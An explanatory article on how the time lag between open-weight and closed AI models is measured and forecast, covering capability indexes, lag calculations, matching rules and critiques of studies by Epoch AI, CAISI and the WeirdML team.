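# Forecasting how far open AI models will trail the frontier by extrapolating recent lags

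## What the lag is and why people forecast it

Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight AI model, while outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service, if at all. The strongest models of recent years have been closed, and open-weight models have matched their performance after a delay of some months, called the lag. Forecasters extrapolate by hand from a few measured lags to estimate when open-weight models will have a given capability, or when the lag will disappear.

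### Open-weight and closed models

Parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts until a model turns inputs into useful outputs. Kimi K3, a large model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Anyone who has a model's weights can run it on their own computers, train it further and pass on copies. Users of a closed model such as Anthropic's Claude send their requests to the developer's servers and never see the weights.

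The terms "open" and "closed" apply to individual models, so one company can release both kinds. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public table of models, lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released on 5 August 2025, as open-weight and OpenAI's GPT-5, released two days later, as closed.

Open-weight is also a weaker condition than open source. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that open source traditionally covers the code and the data as well, and without those nobody can rebuild a model from scratch. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. This hardly matters for the lag, since the weights are enough to use the model. It does matter that nobody can take the weights back. The developer of a closed model can watch for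 misuse, ban a user or withdraw the model, but all of that becomes impossible once copies of the weights are in circulation.

### Benchmarks, indexes and the frontier

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes several that CAISI uses. OTIS-AIME 2025 has 30 advanced school mathematics problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. SWE-Bench Verified has 489 problems from real software projects. The model edits the code, and its score is the share of relevant tests that the edited code passes. In PortBench, which CAISI wrote and does not publish, the model rewrites a command-line program in a different programming language.

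One benchmark is rarely enough to compare two models. The mathematics problems, for example, had become too easy to separate GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, from OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on them and GPT-5.5 scored 100%, but on PortBench they scored 41.7% and 78.0%.

A capability index deals with this by combining many benchmark scores into one number. CAISI explains its own version with an exam. Models are the students and benchmark tasks are the questions. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

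p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a task therefore succeeds half the time. CAISI estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from the table of results. Each model's estimated ability accounts for how hard its tasks were, so models that took different sets of tasks can be placed on one scale. CAISI then rescales the abilities so that a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model has a 50% chance of solving a task, a model 400 points higher has odds of ten to one, or about a 91% chance.

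Other widely used indexes are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. Their scales are unrelated.

The frontier is the best score that any released model has reached so far. Plotted against time, it stays flat until somebody releases a better model, then jumps. The closed and open frontiers are calculated the same way, using only the models in each group. Because the frontier counts only released models, developers may have reached a score earlier with models they kept to themselves.

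### Months and points

The distance between the best closed and the best open-weight model can be measured as a score gap or as a lag. The score gap is the difference in points between the two models on a given date. The lag is a length of time, which *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) defines as D − T, where D is the release date of an open-weight model with a given score and T is the earliest date on which a closed model had that score or a higher one.

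*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives both the score gap and the lag for 3 December 2026, using an Artificial Analysis index built for comparisons over time. The closed leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 and the open-weight leader, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a gap of 31 points. Raschka measured the lag by finding the first closed frontier model to reach 337, which was Claude Fable 5.1, 93 days earlier.

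Moonshot had published the weights on 4 November, and on that day the same count gave 64 days. Neither model changed over the next 29 days, but the lag grew by a day each day because no better open-weight model came out. A score gap, by contrast, stays constant until either side improves on its best model.

Points also can't be compared across indexes. In June 2026, yaroslavvb put GLM-5.2 at 51 on the Intelligence Index and the closed leader at 60. That nine-point gap corresponded to a lag of 3.4 months, while Raschka's 31-point gap corresponded to about three. This is one reason forecasters prefer to measure the lag in months.

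Within a single index, the score gap is roughly the lag in months multiplied by the number of points the closed frontier gains each month. If the closed frontier gains three points a month and open-weight models trail by four months, the gap is about 12 points. If the closed frontier speeds up to six points a month and open-weight models stay four months behind, the gap doubles to about 24 points even though the lag hasn't changed.

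### A forecast from three lags

The whole method fits in a small table. The dates and lags here are invented.

| Open-weight model comes out | A closed model first had that score | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| January, year 1 | April of the year before | 9 months |
| July, year 1 | December of the year before | 7 months |
| January, year 2 | August, year 1 | 5 months |
| July, year 2 (forecast) | April, year 2 | 3 months |

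Each lag is two months shorter than the one before it, so the forecaster subtracts two from five and predicts a lag of three months. The predicted lag can be converted into a date for a capability. If a closed model first performs a task in April of year 2, an open-weight model should perform it in July. Extending the line further gives a lag of one month in January of year 3, zero in April, and minus one month in July, which would mean that open-weight models had taken the lead.

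People do this with real data. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026), a company blog post from June, fits a line through past lags that reaches zero around the date in the title. Raschka's count of 93 days is from that day. Doubleword also doubts the result, because it is based on only one benchmark. Some real series are not much longer than the invented one. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras and finds that the time open models needed to catch up roughly halved from each era to the next, a trend based on three catch-up times.

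The first thing to check about the 3-month forecast is whether the forecaster measured the lags of 9, 7 and 5 months in the same way. The choice of test alone can change a lag by more than the trend does. When CAISI evaluated the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, the model matched closed models about two months old on the benchmarks its developer had chosen to report, but was about eight months behind on CAISI's own suite, which included unpublished tests. Subject matter also affects the lag, though less. CAISI found GLM-5.2 comparable to a closed model from December 2025 overall, but to one from February 2026 on cyber tasks. If the 9 in the table came from private tests and the 5 from a developer's own selection, the difference in tests could account for the entire fall.

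Even with consistent measurements, it is unclear why the lag should keep falling, because a straight line doesn't explain what shortened it. Perhaps open-weight developers learned to copy new methods faster, and a further fall would depend on whether they can get faster still. Or perhaps closed developers had a slow year. Cloutier and colleagues describe the gap as moving in cycles, in which a leading company finds something new and jumps ahead, then the others work out how it was done and catch up. If so, three falling lags might all belong to one catch-up phase, and the next value could as easily be 8 as 3.

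The table also gives no basis for estimating the likely error, because its three lags lie exactly on a line, with no scatter. If each measurement could be off by two months either way, the true lags might have been 7, 7 and 7, with no trend at all. Smaller errors matter too, because extending a line magnifies them. For three equally spaced lags a, b and c, the line of best fit gives (4c + b − 2a)/3 as the next value, so the latest measurement has the most influence. If that measurement were 6 months instead of 5, the forecast for July of year 2 would rise from 3 months to 4.3. The date on which the lag vanishes, which is the answer people are most likely to quote, would move eight months, from April to December of year 3.

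### Who uses lag forecasts

Security officials want to know how much time the lag gives defenders. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), calls the lag a preparation time in which defenders who already have the best closed models can act before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. The question became more pressing in April 2026, when two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had observed. A bank or hospital deciding how fast to replace old software would like to know when anyone will be able to download a model with similar abilities.

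For policymakers, the lag is time to make rules. In 2024 NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, called this the "policymaking runway". Its *Recommendations* argues that a capability may be impossible to remove once it appears in an open-weight model, so restrictions work best before then. Officials can look at closed models to see what is coming, and a longer lag gives them more warning.

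That argument bears on decisions under discussion now. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, August 2026) reported on a framework for voluntary government review of advanced models that would exempt open ones. The effect of this exemption depends partly on the lag. If open-weight models trail by ten months, reviewers will have seen comparable closed models long before the open ones are released. If they trail by two months, there will have been little time to act on the reviewers' findings. Export controls raise the same timing issue. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can still work at the right chokepoints, although developers lose control of weights once they publish them.

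Governments also follow the lag as a measure of national competition, because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. According to NIST, CAISI's parent agency, the US AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate advanced Chinese models and assess the state of the international race. The lag between the two countries differs from the lag between open and closed models, and the two would diverge if American companies released stronger open-weight models or Chinese companies stopped releasing theirs.

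A company choosing a model can pay for the best closed model today or wait for an open-weight model that does the same work for less. AISI compared costs on cyber tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, and GLM-5.2, which came out four months later and performed about as well on AISI's narrower tasks, cost $6.12. A company that can host the model itself also keeps its data in-house and need not worry that a provider will change or retire the model. Whether a company should sign a two-year contract with a closed provider depends a good deal on whether it expects a lag of three months or twelve. It depends even more on whether its work needs a frontier model, since a model from last year is good enough for many tasks.

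Investors care about the lag because a closed developer can charge a premium for a new capability only until about the time an open substitute can be downloaded. Cloutier and colleagues describe the worry that if open models stay close enough at a fraction of the price, models will become a commodity, with disastrous effects on the leading companies' margins. They think their own halving trend is less damaging to those companies than it first appears, partly because benchmarks are an imperfect guide to real work. They still preferred Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, even though the open-weight Kimi K3 may score higher on their composite.

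As of late 2026, published estimates of the lag range from about two months to about ten. The lower estimates tend to come from public benchmarks and from measuring the lag on the day an open-weight model is released, while the higher ones tend to come from tests whose questions the evaluators keep private.

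## How to measure a single lag

To measure one lag, choose a scale on which both kinds of model have scores, and look up the open-weight model's score, S. Then find the first closed model that scored at least as high, and subtract its date, T(S), from the open-weight model's date, D:

L = D − T(S).

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 makes a convenient example. Epoch AI's model table from May 2026 dates it 20 April 2026 and gives it 151.60 points on the ECI, a scale that puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These closed models each set a new record in the year before:

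| Closed model | Release date | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.27 |
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | 148.13 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.21 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.45 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 154.19 |

GPT-5 Pro scores 1.39 points below Kimi K2.6. Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November, was the first model to score above Kimi K2.6, which was released on 20 April. The lag is therefore 153 days, or about five months.

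The search has to run in date order, because choosing the closed model with the most similar score gives a different answer. In the full table, the closest closed score above 151.60 is 152.58, from Claude Sonnet 4.6. That model came out on 17 February 2026, three months after Gemini 3 Pro had passed 151.60, and using it would cut the lag to 62 days.

### Choosing the scale

The lag measured for DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from January 2025, depends heavily on the scale. R1 has 139.72 points in the ECI scores that Epoch AI used for a trend estimate in September 2026. That puts it between two closed OpenAI models, o1-mini (136.64, September 2024) and o1 (142.67, December 2024). The first closed model above R1 is therefore o1, and the lag is 34 days. Raschka gets 130 days for R1, which counts back to 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview.

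Both numbers come from capability indexes. Raschka used the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes as an item response theory estimate, the same family of model as CAISI's exam formula. Even a small difference in how the two indexes rate R1 can produce a 96-day difference in the lag if one rates it above OpenAI's September models and the other rates it below them.

A scale also has to stay the same over time. Raschka avoided the better-known Intelligence Index because its set of tests changes between versions. yaroslavvb used that index but applied a single version, 4.1, to every model. This keeps the comparison consistent, but version 4.1 consists of tests that are hard for today's models, so models from 2023 all score near the bottom and their order is noisy. Either approach can work, as long as the open-weight and closed scores come from the same version.

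A scale that covers a single subject measures the lag in that subject only. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on a cyber version of the ECI, scores at a level the closed frontier had reached six to seven months earlier. On a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, open-weight models trail by about seven months.

### The lag on release day and the average lag

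Raschka's count of Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag rose from 64 days at release to 93 days by 3 December 2026. In general, if an open-weight model has a lag of L days at release, the lag s days later is L + s, until a better open-weight model comes out and the lag drops.

This makes the average lag longer than the lag at release. If a model leads for Δ days, the lag runs from L to L + Δ, and its average is

L + Δ/2.

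Kimi K2.5, for example, scored 148.22 on the ECI. It came out on 27 January 2026, 173 days after GPT-5, the first closed model at that level. The lag then grew by one day each day, reaching 255 days on 19 April, the day before Kimi K2.6 came out. The average lag over those 83 days was 214 days, 41 more than at release.

When releases come at uneven intervals, the lag averaged over all days exceeds the lag at release by more than half the average interval, because the long intervals contain most of the days. Suppose one model leads for 30 days and the next for 170. The average interval is 100 days, half of which is 50, but averaging over all 200 days adds 74.5 days to the lag at release.

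A forecaster who compares a lag at release with an average lag can find a trend where none exists. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's count when its weights came out on 27 July. If no other open-weight model overtook it before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November, the lag would have reached 194 days on 3 November and fallen to 64 the next day. A company that might need an open-weight model at any time should use the average lag, while someone forecasting how good the next release will be should use the lag at release.

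Only a release that sets a new open-weight record updates the overall lag. Amazon's Ergo came out on 1 December with a lag of 175 days, but it scored 323 against 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the overall lag didn't change. Raschka reports Ergo's lag in a separate series for the best American open-weight models.

### Looking back and looking forward

All of these are backward-looking lags, which measure how long ago closed models were at the same level as a given open-weight model. Most people who want a forecast are interested in the forward-looking lag, which is how long open-weight models will take to match today's best closed model. Nobody knows that lag until an open-weight model gets there.

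If both frontiers rose smoothly, the forward-looking lag from a given date would equal the backward-looking lag on the day open-weight models caught up. Real frontiers move in steps, so the two lags can differ widely. DeepSeek-R1 came out 34 days after o1, which gives it a backward-looking lag of 34 days on the ECI. But R1 scored below o1, and no open-weight model reached o1's score until a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 was released on 25 July 2025, so the forward-looking lag for o1 was 220 days.

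The most recent forward-looking lags are also unfinished, which complicates measuring them. The next table uses Epoch AI's scores as of 1 September 2026 and counts Kimi K3 from the day its weights came out.

| Closed frontier model | Release date | First open-weight model to reach its score | Forward-looking lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | Kimi K3 | 251 days |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | Kimi K3 | 228 days |
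| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | Kimi K3 | 172 days |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | None by 1 September | More than 180 days |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | None by 1 September | More than 131 days |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | None by 1 September | More than 84 days |

Dropping the last three rows, which have no final value, biases the estimate downward, because a recent closed model can only have a finished lag if the lag was short. Suppose open-weight developers match half of all closed models after three months and the other half after nine. Among six-month-old closed models, the only finished lags are the three-month ones. A forecaster who drops the others gets an average of three months, when the true average is six.

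The same thing happens in the table if the forecaster looks only at closed models from 2026. Only one lag is finished, at 172 days, and GPT-5.4 Pro's unfinished lag is already longer. Entering the three unfinished lags at their current values also understates them, because they are still growing. It is better to record each as a minimum, such as "more than 180 days", and use methods built for such data, as medical statisticians do for patients who are still alive when a study ends.

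All three finished lags ended on the same day, when Kimi K3 passed three closed models at once. The lags fall from 251 to 228 to 172 because the newer closed models had been out for less time by that day, so the decline is not evidence of a trend.

### Which dates to subtract

A model can have several dates, and sources don't always use the same one. Epoch AI's trend table dates Kimi K3 to 16 July 2026. Beijing Fabu's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* still described the weights as coming soon, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, recorded their publication on 27 July. The first closed model above Kimi K3 on the ECI is GPT-5.4 Pro, so the lag is 133 days using the earlier date and 144 using the later one. The 11-day difference matters little here, but other developers may wait much longer before publishing weights.

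The choice of date can matter more for closed models. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 but didn't offer the full model to developers until 16 April 2025, 117 days later. Epoch AI's table contains both dates. The open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.2, whose first closed match is o3, came out on 1 December 2025. Its lag is 229 days counting from developer access and 346 days counting from the announcement.

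For most purposes, a lag is best measured from the day customers could first use the closed model to the day anyone could download the open-weight one. These dates matter to a company choosing between the models, or to a defender who wants to use a closed model before attackers have an open equivalent. They are also easier to defend as measurements. For example, outsiders could not run their own tests on o3 in December 2024, and the score in the table belongs to the version released in April. Raschka also uses publicly available closed models and the date weights were published.

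To measure how far open-weight developers trail the research inside closed companies, a forecaster might prefer the announcement date, though even that would be too late if the companies had comparable models earlier and never announced them. The forecaster should use the same convention for every model in the series.

### When a score counts as a match

The simplest matching rule compares each model's point score, which is the single best estimate of its ability. A closed model at 150.00 matches an open-weight model at 149.94 but not one at 150.01. This rule is easy to check, and all the calculations so far use it.

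Its weakness is that tiny differences in score can change the lag by months. Kimi K2.5, at 148.22, is only 0.09 points above o3-pro. If it had scored 0.1 points less, o3-pro would have been the first closed model at or above its level, and the lag at release would have been 231 days instead of 173. No benchmark index is accurate enough to measure a difference that small.

Revisions to the scores have the same effect. Z.ai's GLM-5.1, released on 7 April 2026, scored 149.94 in Epoch AI's May table, just below GPT-5, so its first match was GPT-5 and its lag was 243 days. In the September scores it had gained less than one point, reaching 150.85, which put it above both GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro. Its first match became Gemini 3 Pro, and its lag fell by more than three months, to 140 days.

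Treating two models as level whenever their error ranges overlap is far too generous a rule for measuring a lag. In the May table, Kimi K2.6 has a range of 148.44 to 159.28, while GPT-5.4 Pro, the closed leader on the day Kimi K2.6 was released, has a range of 155.08 to 165.39. Because these ranges overlap, Kimi K2.6 would have no lag under this rule, despite being six points behind.

Epoch AI uses a more careful version based on bootstrapping. It repeatedly draws a random sample of the benchmark results, with some results appearing more than once and others not at all, and recalculates every model's ECI from each sample. An open-weight model counts as having caught up with a closed frontier model if it scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. Both scores come from the same recalculation, so an error that pushes the whole scale up or down cancels out. Separate error ranges include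 that shared error, which is why they overlap so easily.

The 5% rule still favours short lags. It effectively picks the most recent closed frontier model that Epoch can't confidently call better than the open-weight model. An open-weight model can pass that test even if it loses 95% of the comparisons and is probably worse. The rule also makes the lag depend on the amount of data. When a new open-weight model has few benchmark results, its score is uncertain, so it could be tied with more of the recent closed models, and the measured lag shrinks. For a forecast, point scores are probably the better default, with the 5% rule as a lower estimate.

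### Rebuilding Epoch's four-month average

In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January, slightly more than the three months in its previous estimate. The average covers every day from 1 January to 28 May. Anyone can repeat the calculation from the published table using point scores, and only three open-weight models are needed:

| Days in 2026 | Best open-weight model | First closed match | Lag during the period | Average |
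|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–26 January | DeepSeek-V3.2 (146.46) | o3, 16 April 2025 | 260 to 285 days | 272.5 days |
| 27 January–19 April | Kimi K2.5 (148.22) | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 173 to 255 days | 214 days |
| 20 April–28 May | Kimi K2.6 (151.60) | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 153 to 191 days | 172 days |

The periods last 26, 83 and 39 days. Weighting the averages by those lengths gives 213 days, or 7.0 months. Epoch's table doesn't show whether GLM-5.1 is open-weight, but including it doesn't change the result, because its first match in the May scores is GPT-5, as it is for Kimi K2.5.

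Most of the difference between the seven-month and four-month estimates comes from the matching rule. Epoch AI notes that its four-month estimate rises to six months if the open-weight model must have the higher point score.

A one-month gap remains between Epoch's six months and the table's 7.0, and the published method doesn't explain it. Slightly different scores might be part of the reason. Repeating the calculation with the September scores, and counting GLM-5.1 as open-weight, gives 6.7 months. Rounding could account for some of the remaining gap, but this is a guess. A forecaster using point scores should quote a lag of six to seven months for this period and say which rule produced that figure.

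### Converting points into months

The rule that the score gap is roughly the lag times the speed of the closed frontier also works in reverse, as a quick check on a lag:

lag in months ≈ 12 × score gap / points gained per year.

To estimate the speed, Epoch AI fitted a straight line through the 13 reasoning models that set an ECI record on release, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. (Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering.) The line rises by 14 points a year. The average score gap from January to May 2026 was 8 points, so the formula gives 12 × 8 / 14, or about 6.9 months.

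This is consistent with the 7.0 months from point scores but not with Epoch AI's headline of four, because Epoch AI calculated its two headline figures under different rules. The 8 points are the difference between the best closed and best open-weight scores, while the four months allow for uncertainty in the open-weight model's favour. At 14 points a year, moving from six months to four equals about 2.3 points, so the 5% rule is roughly like adding two points to each open-weight model's score before looking for a match.

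Uncertainty in the size of the gap can't account for the disagreement, because Epoch's 90% interval for the average gap, 7 to 11 points, converts to 6 to 9.4 months. Dividing the two headline figures also overstates how fast the frontier is moving. Eight points in four months would be 24 points a year, well above the measured trend.

A related shortcut is to use the date when the trend line reached the open-weight model's score, but this tends to give longer lags. In the September scores, Kimi K2.6 has 151.00 points, which the line reached around 31 August 2025. That makes the lag 232 days, compared with 153 from the first closed match. The line passes through the scores of record-setting models on their release dates, but between those dates the actual frontier stays flat while the line keeps rising. Closed models therefore tend to reach a given score later than the line does. Dividing the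 score gap by the trend mostly avoids this problem because the closed leader's score is usually below the line too, so the two errors roughly cancel.

The speed must come from the same scale and the same period as the gap. For models without reasoning, up to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, Epoch AI found a trend of only 6 points a year. At that speed, the same 8-point gap would mean a lag of 16 months.

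## How to assemble a series of past lags

A forecast needs several past lags, but combining published estimates from different sources can produce a misleading trend. On the Intelligence Index, yaroslavvb measured a lag that rose from 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, to 3.4 months for GLM-5.2, released that June. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind and later put GLM-5.2 about six months behind, so its estimates fell. Combining yaroslavvb's figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro with CAISI's for GLM-5.2 would make the lag appear to nearly triple in two months, while the reverse pairing would make it appear to fall by more than half.

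### What has to stay the same

Lags form a series only if the same evaluator measured them all on the same scale, used the same rule for deciding when an open model had matched a frontier one, and tested all the relevant models.

A single scale is hard to keep for long because people design each benchmark to separate the models of their own time, and developers then improve their scores until it no longer does. Cloutier and colleagues argue that using one set of benchmarks for every year is a mistake, so they picked new tests for each of their three eras, set the best score in each era to 100 and averaged the tests with equal weight.

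That keeps every test informative, but their halving trend then compares results from three different scales. The trend also depends on which closed model each lag is measured from. In the reasoning era, DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1 caught up with o1-preview after 8.5 months. In the agentic era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, close to half as long. But GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2, a fall of less than a third, and GPT-5.2 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.5 on their tests.

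Epoch AI tries to keep one scale by fitting its index to 59 benchmarks going back to 2023, with scores for 264 models. New results can change old scores, as happened with GLM-5.1. OpenAI's o3 rose from 144.16 points in the October 2025 version to 147.27 in the May 2026 version, so anyone adding a new lag to an old series should recalculate the old lags rather than copy them.

Two long-running indexes can still produce differently shaped histories of the lag. For DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, yaroslavvb found a lag of 9.8 months, the widest in that series. In Epoch AI's October 2025 scores, the first closed models to score above DeepSeek-V3 are o1-mini and o1-preview from September 2024, which makes the lag 3.4 months. A forum post from June 2026, *How far do open weights trail the frontier*, redrew a chart of lags on the Artificial Analysis index using Epoch AI's scores. The original chart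 showed the lag collapsing suddenly at the end, and the new chart diverged from the original.

The evaluator matters because small choices in running a test change the score. CAISI ran its mathematics tests with a prompt that Z.ai supplied, and without it the scores were 5–10% lower. CAISI also notes that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, supporting software and computing budgets. If the closed scores in a series come from one evaluator and the open-weight scores from another, the measured lag will partly reflect these differences in testing.

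A lag comes out too short if nobody tested the first closed model to reach a score, and too long if nobody tested the first open-weight model to reach it. In October 2025 Epoch AI had too few results to score several recent open-weight models, including the July version of Alibaba's Qwen3, and warned that the current lag probably looked larger than it was. The best open-weight model with a score was the May update of DeepSeek-R1. The first closed model to match it was o1, so the lag on 30 October stood at 317 days. Qwen3 later received a score that o3 was the first closed model to match. Including that score reduces the lag for 30 October to 197 days.

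### The WeirdML team's 17 benchmarks

*How far behind are open models?*, published on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, is the broadest attempt to build a consistent series. It was written by the makers of WeirdML, a private benchmark of unusual machine-learning programming tasks. The paper extracts about 110 lags from nine public and eight private benchmarks, mostly from Epoch AI's collection. It finds a current lag of 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months on public ones. In both groups the lag was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

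The team uses score thresholds, spaced five percentage points apart on most benchmarks. The lag at each threshold is the time between the first closed model to cross it and the first open-weight model to do so. For example, DeepSeek-R1 crossed several thresholds that o1-preview had been the first to cross, giving a lag of 4.3 months. If the same two models set the lag at several thresholds on one benchmark, the team counts that lag once. It dates each lag to the release of the open-weight model and draws a smoothed curve through the points, with 90% bands from resampling.

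Few benchmarks have results for every important model, so the team had to decide which crossings to trust. For each threshold, Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether the two models could plausibly have been the first of their kind to cross it, and rejected the point if an untested model would probably have changed the lag a lot. The team published Claude's reasons and overruled some of its rejections, but none of its acceptances. Someone else could reasonably end up with a different set of points.

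The team did not use CAISI's score of 46% for DeepSeek V4 Pro on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, because it preferred not to mix CAISI's scores with official ones. CAISI scored Claude Opus 4.6 at 63%, while the official score was about 69%, partly because CAISI combines the tasks differently. Comparing CAISI's 46% with official scores for closed models would probably have made DeepSeek V4 Pro look too weak.

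The threshold method doesn't measure the lag at release. Suppose closed models first reach 50% in January, 55% in April and 60% in July, while the best open-weight model stays at 45%. In October a new open-weight model scores 60%. It reaches all three thresholds at once, with lags of nine, six and three months. If a different closed model was first to reach each threshold, all three lags count, and their average is six months. But the lag at release is only three months, because closed models first reached 60% in July.

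This happened with Kimi K2.5, which produced a data point of about ten months even though the team told a reader that the model was less than ten months behind. The team measured how long each gap had been open when a new release closed it, so their statement that the best open-weight models match closed models from 8 to 10 months ago is probably a little too pessimistic, even if every score is right.

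The series also leaves out unfinished lags, which biases it in the opposite direction. In an earlier study of WeirdML alone, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open-weight models had not caught up with o1's advance after 11 months, and that lag could enter the series only once they did.

The team lists several other weaknesses. One is that the first model to cross a threshold has often had a lucky run, which favors the group with more tested models. If the threshold is 50%, every model's true level is 48%, and the random error has a standard deviation of two points, each model has a 16% chance of crossing. The chance that at least one crosses is 82% with ten closed models and 40% with three open-weight models. Closed models would therefore tend to cross first, and the measured lag would be positive even though the two groups are equally good.

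Hosting can also lengthen the measured lag. Evaluators often run Chinese open-weight models on other companies' servers to keep private test questions from the developers, and a faulty set-up there can lower the scores without anyone noticing.

The early data are the weakest. The team audited the 17 benchmarks and found that a single independent evaluator had run every model under the same conditions on only six of them. For GSM8K, an old set of school mathematics problems, about 70% of the scores came from the models' developers. The fall in the lag before January 2025 is therefore less certain than the rise afterwards, which is measured mostly with better tests.

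The rise appears in both groups of benchmarks, which have no tests in common. The team says this suggests, but does not demonstrate, that the trend is real. The agreement between the groups is weaker support than it sounds, because both curves are based on the same models. DeepSeek-R1 was unusually close to the closed frontier, so a series that starts with it will tend to rise on any set of tests.

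Other observers described the same period differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that the gap had narrowed since the previous edition in January 2025, and estimated that closed models were less than a year ahead on prominent benchmarks. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) described a lag of about six months that was "holding steady". Part of the disagreement may come from the starting point, since a comparison with 2024 begins before DeepSeek-R1's release.

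### Why private tests give longer lags

The usual explanation for the difference between public and private tests is contamination. Questions from a public benchmark circulate online, often with their answers, and can end up in a model's training data. A developer can also train on large numbers of tasks that closely resemble the test. Either way, the score rises more than the model's general ability does. Closed developers can do this too, so it shortens the measured lag only if open-weight developers do it more. The WeirdML team thinks they do. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, presumes in his newsletter Interconnects that the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks because they want to appear close behind the best closed models, but he also considers their models genuinely strong.

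The kind of task could also explain some of the difference. All three benchmarks in the WeirdML team's reasoning category are private, so their data can't separate the effect of privacy from that of task type. Lambert names WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2 as tests on which open-weight models are very far behind, but says these models do unexpectedly well on many other obscure tests. Both of his examples are among the study's eight private benchmarks, so a different set of eight might well have given a shorter lag.

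Several flaws in the data also widen the gap between the public and private results. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and has access to most of them, which may have raised its models' scores. ARC-AGI questions pass through closed developers' servers during testing. Both would lengthen the private lag, as would bad hosting of open-weight models. Among the public tests, every open-weight crossing on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, relies on self-reported scores, which are more likely to be too high than too low and so probably shorten the public lag. The real difference is therefore probably smaller than the nearly twofold difference the study found.

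It is unlikely to be zero, though, since CAISI avoided some of these problems and still found a long lag. The lag in everyday work could be longer than on any benchmark. The WeirdML team suspects this because large closed developers have more varied data and more feedback from business customers, but they call it speculation. Import AI (2026) reported another hint, which is that AISI's cyber tests found a larger gap on long attacks than on narrow tasks.

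### CAISI's eight months and six months

CAISI's comparison of DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5, then about eight months old, rests on nine benchmarks in five subjects. These six show where the lag comes from:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
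| PortBench (software, unpublished) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, semi-private) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

On well-known mathematics and science tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February 2026. It fell well behind on the last three benchmarks, none of which appeared in DeepSeek's own report. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it can't have picked these three to make the model look bad. Contamination explains at most part of the difference between these results, because the cyber benchmark is public.

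CAISI's weighting also lengthens the lag. It weights five subjects equally, so the three mathematics benchmarks, on which the models barely differ, together count for only a fifth of the result, the same as cyber or abstract reasoning. Overall, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which on CAISI's scale means GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of solving a given task.

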